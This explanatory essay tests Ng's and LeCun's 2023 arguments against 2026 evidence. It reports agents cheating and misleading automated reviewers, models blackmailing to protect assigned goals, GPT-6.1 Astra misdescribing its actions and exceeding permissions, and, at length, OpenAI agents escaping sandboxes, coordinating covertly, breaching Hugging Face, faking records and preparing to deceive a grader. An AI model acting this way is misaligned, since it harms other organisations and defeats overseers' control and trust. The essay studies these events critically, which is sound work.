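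LeCun's view had changed little by September 2026. He told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that language models were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). He thought an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge one day, but not in the next three years. Two weeks later, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

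According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026), LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He also said that companies can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a more favourable view of fine-tuning than he took in 2023. He ruled out a sudden leap to an all-powerful AI because, he said, progress comes gradually and in many fields.

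LeCun's exception for mathematics and software matches how reasoning models are trained. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so reinforcement learning gets plenty of feedback in those two fields, and much less in fields where success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm. LeCun can therefore treat the two fields as special cases that are weak evidence about intelligence in general.

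But software is hard to set aside, because AI companies do most of their research by writing it. If models can help build better models faster, progress in software may spread to other fields. LeCun could answer that research also takes judgment, and METR's staff would probably agree, since they found none of the AI-designed tests useful.

He had sounded less categorical in June, when he told the VivaTech conference in Paris that better language models could be one path but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer. Language models that could slowly reach human ability would call for different precautions from ones that could never reach it.

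### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), a Paris company that aims to build the alternative. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, which Observer called the largest seed round, or first major investment, in the history of European start-ups. Its investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. Alex LeBrun, a former head of engineering at Meta's AI research group, runs the company. Its first partner is Nabla, a health AI firm he co-founded.

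AMI Labs is building the world models that LeCun's design calls for, using a method called joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). LeCun argues that AI should learn from more than text, saying that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than the largest chatbot has read about, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The company hopes to use its models in factories, robots, wearable devices and health care. It said at its launch that research would come first and commercial partners later (Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde*).

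The published research is encouraging but early. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers that LeCun's circle released in late May as support for the abstract summaries that JEPA aims at, and as evidence that current models are brittle and fail when conditions change. Others are making similar bets. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) opens with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he had hit a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models.

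None of the leading general-purpose systems uses LeCun's complete design. He himself complains of a "monoculture" of language models, and he told his Paris audience that large companies all stay with the dominant approach for fear of falling behind. His 2023 prediction that new ideas would make future systems much more controllable cannot yet be judged for his own design, because nobody has finished building it. The prediction did not describe the systems that companies built over the next three years, which are the ones a pause would have affected.

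LeCun says that only an intelligence greater than ours could pose the dangers people talk about, and that language models can't become one. Alliancy's reporter pointed out that if both claims are true, the machines to worry about are the ones LeCun is trying to build.

### How far away is AGI now?

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, after METR published the results of an inspection in which four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but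 had little confidence in that conclusion.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also thought its index might exaggerate the improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, an objection Naam also makes.

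The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless gave the report more weight than any other single source when it revised its forecasts. It now expects a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that can take over AI research, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had expected this around 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance for 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He also doubts that the report should have surprised anyone who had been listening to the companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle and that many of their premises are still hotly contested.

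AI researchers as a group gave much later dates when the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed them in autumn 2023, before the first reasoning models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that they gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about machines able to take over every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116.

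| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent chance by 2047 |
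| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines that can take over every occupation | 50 per cent chance by 2116 |
| LeCun, September 2026 | AI superior to human intelligence | Not within three years |
| Ng, April 2023 | "Some sort of AGI" | Perhaps 2053 to 2073 |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions. A system could take over AI research and still be unable to load a dishwasher. But definitions can't explain all of it, because a machine that does every task better than people could presumably also do every job, yet the researchers' forecasts for the two are 69 years apart. Forecasts that depend so much on the wording of the question deserve only limited trust.

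It is too early to tell whether Ng's forecast was right. It was ordinary by 2023 standards, since one of the researchers' two dates falls six years before his range and the other long after it. But it was a poor basis for dismissing a six-month pause, because serious forecasters now give a substantial chance to dates more than 20 years earlier than his.

LeCun's forecast of "next few decades" is also undecided, and it is hard to see how it could fail soon. If AGI arrived in 2028, his words would be true, but his conclusion from them, that safety work could wait for a blueprint, would look very bad. His newer forecast is easier to test because it fails if a machine surpasses human intelligence before September 2029.

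## Has training made models do what their makers intend?

The AI systems companies built after 2023 were still language models, so controlling them has depended largely on training. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, from April 2023, both men were optimistic about controlling AI. Ng thought instruction tuning had already made models behave noticeably better, and he preferred "doubling down on AI safety" to a blanket pause. LeCun expected engineers to design objectives that would make machines "non-dominant, submissive", or at least obedient to rules that serve humanity.

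### What instruction tuning had achieved by 2023

Ng was talking about the move from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. The best public evidence for his claim came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT using supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

They hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with examples of good answers. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to another 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual way to fit such a network is to choose scores that make this formula match the rankings as closely as possible:

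P(contractor prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that a contractor will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. In the last phase, the researchers trained InstructGPT to earn high scores on 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels. The objective of that phase was therefore a prediction of what the contractors would like. The researchers said they wanted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the objective itself came from the contractors' rankings, so InstructGPT is a poor example of the designed objectives LeCun had in mind.

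The training still worked well. Contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest version to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It could also follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were rare in the fine-tuning data. This is weak evidence against the worry, shared by LeCun, Bengio and Russell, that good behaviour would not carry over to new situations.

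Ng was right that this was real progress. His remark that models had become "much less toxic" is more generous than these results, because InstructGPT produced only about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. (Ng also had later models in mind, which these figures don't cover.)

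Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Contractors can also reward only what they can judge, so a persuasive wrong answer may score well. These contractors were judging pieces of text, and an agent that works for hours through a series of tools gives its makers far more to check.

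### Agents that repair other models

By 2026, AI agents could do some of the work of correcting faults in models' behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals). Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

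For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then tested the result, and the agents could read one another's scores before trying again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

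The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined three to five tests for each fault using the geometric mean, which multiplies together the share of the gap closed on each test and takes the corresponding root. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing the fault on one test and ignoring the others.

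For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced safety researchers offered ideas, the agents did better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues admit that the comparison was uneven, because each human had up to eight hours and a single attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

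The agents reduced the faults but fell some way short of curing them. In two runs on sycophancy, done to find out which parts of the set-up mattered, the complete set-up closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on alignment. The released model, which had been through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The scores are impressively close, but they covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to repair, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

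This is very good evidence for Ng's routine of finding faults and fixing them, and suggests that the fixing could become cheap, at about $4 an hour per agent. But somebody first has to find the fault and build several good tests for it. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't generalise. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would last if a company then trained the model heavily on other tasks, as companies normally do.

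The agents doing the repairs sometimes cheated too. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), a count that leaves out any cheating they missed. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Nobody had trained the agents to cheat or asked them to. The cheating did not affect the reported results.

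### Narrow faults that spread

A 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues makes repair look less secure. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes, and the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of such answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the fault had spread. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one other model, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and it did not appear when the code was secure or when the insecure code was presented as teaching material.

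Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. A version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and subtle errors are also the easiest to miss when a company checks its training data.

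The same experiments also give Ng some support. Training on about 200 harmless examples completely reversed the damage from the insecure code. Ordinary data written by people caused broad misbehaviour only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. So the fault spreads easily in the laboratory, but a company that notices it can remove it with little extra training.

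Both teams looked inside the models for an explanation. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the versions trained on bad examples behave better. Nadaf found a comparable pattern in a smaller model before any harmful training. When he blocked the pattern throughout that training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When he added it to the untouched model, the rate rose as high as 45.4 per cent. On this account, the bad examples move the model towards a kind of character it could already play and teach it very little that is new.

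Nadaf studied only one model, and blocking the pattern also stopped it from learning the narrow task. His training runs on code did not reproduce the original contrast. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the same code presented as teaching material. Models evidently differ a good deal in how they respond to such training.

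### Rewards that a model can cheat

In those experiments the researchers fed the model bad examples or rewarded wrong answers. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens tested a more ordinary mistake, a reward that seems reasonable but is slightly wrong. They trained 11 small models to please simulated users. Half of the users wanted sound advice and half wanted approval for something harmful. In one example, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asks about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the reply praises the idea and encourages the user to go ahead. A stressed new parent who asks about smoking gets sensible suggestions instead.

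The reward did not force the models to do harm, because a kind, well-phrased refusal could also score highly. Larger models mostly found this safer way to please users when acting as a life coach, and the correlation between model size and harm was −0.84. When the model was a general assistant that gave advice, the correlation was +0.81, meaning larger models tended to do more harm. The researchers traced the difference to details such as the role the model had been given.

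Most existing safety tests also failed to predict which models would go wrong. This is a problem for Ng's method, which relies on small trials to reveal faults before they reach the public. The models were small and several years behind the best ones, and another model simulated the users, so the correlations may not apply to commercial systems.

The experiment also bears on LeCun's claim, but less directly. The researchers chose a flawed objective on purpose, so the experiment can't show that a company would choose one. LeCun's example of Facebook and its clicks is better evidence of that. Eshuijs and colleagues add that a model may behave well with most people while exploiting those who are easiest to exploit, so average results can hide the fault.

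Anthropic and OpenAI have found something similar in their own training. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as summarised by Eshuijs and colleagues, models learned to cheat in the environments used for production training and then misbehaved more widely, including in realistic agent tasks. Several countermeasures worked. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that cheating on real coding tasks did not make a model broadly malicious, but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. The two companies therefore disagree about how far the misbehaviour spreads. Outsiders can't easily settle this because studies of closed models leave out many of the details needed to repeat them, a complaint Eshuijs and colleagues make about Anthropic's work.

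### Blackmail in a simulated office

Anthropic's best-known experiments, also from 2025, gave models a goal and put them in situations where only a harmful action would protect it. VentureBeat reported that leading models from several companies resorted to blackmail at rates of 65 to 96 per cent. The scenarios were built to leave the models very few options, so these rates don't predict how often an AI assistant will blackmail people in ordinary office use.

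In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied scenarios in which a model must either do some harm to keep its goal or refuse and lose it. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same dilemmas in eight forms, ranging from a choice between two lettered answers to a simulated mailbox that the model had to search.

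They first had the model compare the goals with each other in pairs, and then the harms. This gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. The harms ran up to 100 deaths. In the two-letter version, a simple sum of the two scores explained more than half of the variation in the model's choices, including choices that the researchers had held back when fitting the sum. Roughly:

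leaning towards harm = a + b × importance of the goal − c × severity of the harm

So the model treated harm as a penalty that a sufficiently important goal could outweigh. LeCun's guardrails are penalties too, and the hospital robot would also run over a patient if the task mattered enough and the penalty were too small. But engineers would choose the penalty for LeCun's robot and could raise it. Qwen's b and c came out of its training without anyone choosing them, and its makers would need an experiment like this one to discover them.

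Jaipersaud and Creager also split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

rate of harmful actions = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

The table applies this to two invented agents.

| Agent | Runs that reach a decision | Decisions that are harmful | Rate of harmful actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Second agent | 100% | 8% | 8% |

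The second agent usually refuses to do harm, while the first seldom gets far enough to face the choice. A more capable version of the first might face it every time, but a company that looked only at the last column would think the two agents equally safe. As with the first agent, Qwen's low rates of harm when acting as an agent in a simulated office came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and less from refusals.

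The form of the dilemma also mattered. A fictional background story made the model more likely to refuse, which doesn't support the suspicion that stories make models behave like villains. The model did harm more often when asked to act through a tool rather than in words, and less often when it had to discover the facts for itself. The same model may therefore have a very different blackmail rate in another scenario. This is a strong reason to distrust the headline numbers, but not to dismiss the behaviour, because the background story left the ranking of the dilemmas from most to least risky roughly unchanged.

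### Models that recognise a test

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of this general kind. Three members of the team independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, covered the subject fully and applied outside the laboratory. None of the studies did very well on the last point. It was often unclear whether a model was deceiving people in pursuit of a goal or matching patterns in an artificial prompt. The team concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that it points that way but has serious weaknesses, and did not estimate a probability.

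Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so hostility does not explain this modest verdict. But the verdict covers models released up to mid-2025, which are now well out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes growing experimental evidence of deception, but too little evidence overall to say whether today's tendencies would develop into a loss of control.

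Critics usually assume that artificial tests make models look worse than they are. They can also make models look better. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models can now often detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. (Uuk and colleagues had found that the evidence leaned slightly against this sort of self-awareness in earlier models, though they called it the property most sensitive to how one measures it.)

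The problem is worst for training meant to remove deception. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study of training against scheming, meaning the pursuit of hidden aims behind a show of cooperation. They warned that models may recognise when they are being tested. If such training lowers the rate of scheming, some of the improvement may come from models behaving well because they detected the test. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their trials on larger models by rejecting any method that made a model more aware of being tested. This precaution is sensible if researchers can measure that awareness reliably.

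### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

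Jain also said the model was less prone to "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This improvement may be connected to the failures, since a model that has learned to keep going at an obstacle may also try to get around a missing permission. That is a guess, but it is the kind of trade-off Jain described when explaining the decision.

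Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. Ng could reasonably cite this as an example of his routine, since the company tested a product, found faults and held it back while it tried to repair them. The decision came after OpenAI's agents had caused trouble on real networks, so the company had more than laboratory results to worry about.

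But the episode counts against the idea that each generation of models will be better behaved than the last. GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same company as InstructGPT more than four years later, yet it was less honest about its own work than the model it was meant to replace. The press accounts give no rates, so the size of the decline is unclear. A small decline in a very demanding test would mean much less than frequent lying about ordinary work.

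### Did the models want anything?

The models in these experiments had goals in the behavioural sense, although Andreessen had called it a category error to credit AI with goals. Without being asked to, some agents cheated to get a better score, and some models turned to blackmail to protect a task they had been assigned.

LeCun's version of the claim, that machines would have no drive to dominate, does better, since none of these experiments found a lasting desire for power. The blackmailing models used harm as a means of protecting goals that researchers had given them. Russell predicted roughly this with his coffee robot, which had no interest in power either. But the results support him less than it may appear, because the researchers made harm the only effective means. An agent with many harmless ways to finish its job might never consider blackmail.

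Critics can also argue that the models were imitating people, since human writing has many stories about blackmailers and about computers that refuse to be switched off. Jaipersaud and Creager's results don't rule this out, because a model that imitates people would weigh goals against harms, as people do. The work on toxic personas somewhat supports this explanation.

Explaining this behaviour as imitation is still a poor defence of LeCun's argument. He and Zador reasoned that AI would lack the urge to dominate because it had never been through natural selection, but language models learned from the writing of humans, who had. Russell suggested in 2023 that human aims might lie dormant in such a model until something activated them, and Nadaf's pattern, present before the harmful training and easy to strengthen, looks a little like that. A persona is much less than an aim, since a model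 that recommends robbing a bank has no plan to rob one. But it would matter very little to the owner of a company's email system whether an agent that sent a threat was pursuing a goal or playing a part.

LeCun can answer that all of these systems are language models, not the kind of machine he proposed. The experiments support his complaint about fine-tuning, but they can't show whether his own design would do better. They also give some reason to doubt that people clever enough to build the machine will easily find good objectives for it. OpenAI's researchers built InstructGPT and said it should be helpful, honest and harmless, but they relied on rankings by 40 contractors to turn those words into an objective.

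## Have AI systems escaped, and could people stop them?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from all customers, but some other OpenAI models had already broken into another company's systems. Such incidents test three claims that Ng and LeCun made in April 2023. Ng saw no realistic risk of AI escape for decades or longer, and thought people could shut down a harmful system fairly quickly. LeCun expected harm to appear on a small scale first, so people could correct it before it grew.

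The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, data and code. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. It also let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. A successful agent obtains a "flag", a string of characters that proves the break-in worked. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its commercial products from doing this kind of work. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

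About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The company had trained this model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The remaining agents ran on a version of the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

Some of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw the agent was supposed to use couldn't produce the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's technical report, those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules.

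### The warnings of May and June

The problems had started during training two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent needed a missing file and left a note on an internal server that supplied software to the agents, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet in ways that OpenAI had tried to block. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time.

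On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it failed. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the server offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July.

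OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the people leading this response did not know the significance of the message board, although the other team had seen it six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July.

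### The attack

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). No person had told them to use the board or organize themselves on it. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked for help there, and within three hours 53 agents were writing on the board. Another agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. The agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

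On 11 July, agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 servers, took login credentials, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. About 700 agents took part. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

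At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. This weakened the attack before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, but nobody has shown that a person intended the sudden stop.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

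Meanwhile, agents had begun targeting OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool, and gained control of a machine in the company's research network. On 20 July, OpenAI found credentials that its agents had taken from Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. It told Hugging Face that day and the public a day later.

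### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days preparing to deceive this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

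The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scoring program. METR used AI to classify the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave during the busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
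| Shared computers or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The third row looks like the resource-seeking that Russell had predicted. But these agents were much less concerned with self-preservation than his coffee robot. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the others. One agent went ahead after a coordinator asked it to accept "permadeath". Many volunteers had little to lose, since they already expected the scoring program to fail them, but their behaviour still doesn't fit a simple picture of machines that each protect themselves to finish a task.

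The agents also paid little attention to people. METR found only rare, weak signs that they reasoned about hiding from humans, although they often reasoned about evading automated security checks. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries the agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scoring program. A handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none did. One refused to join because the activity was malicious. Another recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it".

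These findings are less certain than they look from the numbers. METR had six days at OpenAI and far more text than its staff could read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

### Was this an AI escape?

The attack wasn't an escape in Ng's sense, because people stopped the agents. Hugging Face locked them out and OpenAI ended the runs. OpenAI doesn't describe any agent resisting shutdown. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that the agents earned no money, bought no computing power and did not replicate themselves. They sent commands to other organisations' machines but still depended on computers that somebody else paid for.

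The agents came closest to an escape in Ng's sense after 5 and 6 July, when people closed the known routes to the internet during a repair. The agents found another route within two days. But those people thought they were repairing a server and did not know they were dealing with hundreds of cooperating agents, so the episode hardly shows that agents can escape people who are doing their best to stop them.

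Ng's forecast, as he meant it, is therefore undecided, because it covers decades and only a little over three years have passed. A forecast that AI would not leave a sandbox and break into another organisation's systems would have failed.

The narrower event still makes it harder to defend his forecast that the risk was unrealistic for decades. The agents showed several abilities that a real escape would require, such as finding unknown security flaws, using other people's computers and continuing after defenders closed a route. They lacked others, including a way to pay for their own computers and, apparently, a goal of getting away from their makers.

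### How quickly people stopped them

Ng's claim about shutting systems down gives different results depending on when the clock starts.

| What people had to do | Start | End | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face: shut the agents out | First intrusion, 11 July | Access cut, 13 July | About 2 days |
| OpenAI: notice that something was wrong | Agents back on the internet, 8 July | Alert, 19 July | 11 days 12 hours |
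| OpenAI: act on the alert | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | First runs stopped, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI: shut down every version of the research model | Alert, 19 July | Last version shut down, 29 July | About 10 days |

Ng's claim that people could shut down a harmful system fairly quickly held up in its original sense. OpenAI shut the system down within hours of connecting the alert to its agents. The models ran on the company's own machines, a condition Ng's argument depends on. OpenAI took longer to find and close the last version of the research model, but it describes that version as little used.

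The claim failed if the response is timed from when the agents got out. Eleven days passed between their return to the internet and the first action to stop them, and 98 per cent of that time came before the alert. That is slow when agents can go from one machine to administrator-level access in half a day. The delay was nearly eight weeks if counted from the first unauthorised internet access in May.

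Ng's off switch also works only if the people who control it know they need to use it. Hugging Face noticed the attack but had no way to switch the agents off. OpenAI could have switched them off at any time but didn't know that its agents were responsible. A law giving the government power to shut down servers would not have helped either company, because nobody knew which servers to shut down.

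Stopping the agents did not remove everything they had left behind. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and close 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model had used material left over from the earlier attack to regain control of the software server.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company calculates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring knowing about this incident, so detecting it afterwards is an easy test.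 The method also depends on agents still writing down what they are doing. In July they usually did, even while they were faking other parts of their records.

### Small harms, and whether people corrected them

LeCun was right that problems would appear on a small scale first. The May notes harmed nobody, but they revealed the two behaviors that made the July attack possible, communicating without permission and getting around the internet block. The attack was serious for Hugging Face but far from a catastrophe. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

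People didn't correct the problem while it was small, though. OpenAI had useful evidence in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time it either let the work continue or repaired only part of the fault. The July repair closed particular routes but left the agents with the same impossible tasks and tendency to look for workarounds. The harm also happened before any product launch, and Ng's routine of gradual release gives no protection against a model that can break into other companies during testing.

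Other incidents show that companies can take months to discover or disclose such failures. OpenAI's agents gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. The company disclosed only in late September, shortly before it paused training of its latest models, that its agents had probed government websites, the Associated Press reported.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests went back to April. One model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The disclosure suggests that the problem was not limited to OpenAI's research model or its sandboxes.

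On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs again got past the company's internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run, according to Press Trust of India. This was two months after the Hugging Face incident and less than four weeks after OpenAI had published its plan to prevent another.

The recurrence is evidence against any claim that OpenAI had already corrected the problem, but it is weaker evidence against LeCun's claim. He did not promise that the first repair would work, and questioning a chatbot is much less harmful than breaking into a company. If failures keep getting smaller and people catch them sooner, the September incident will look like a step in the process that he and Ng described. But one smaller incident can't establish a trend, particularly when companies have disclosed others late.

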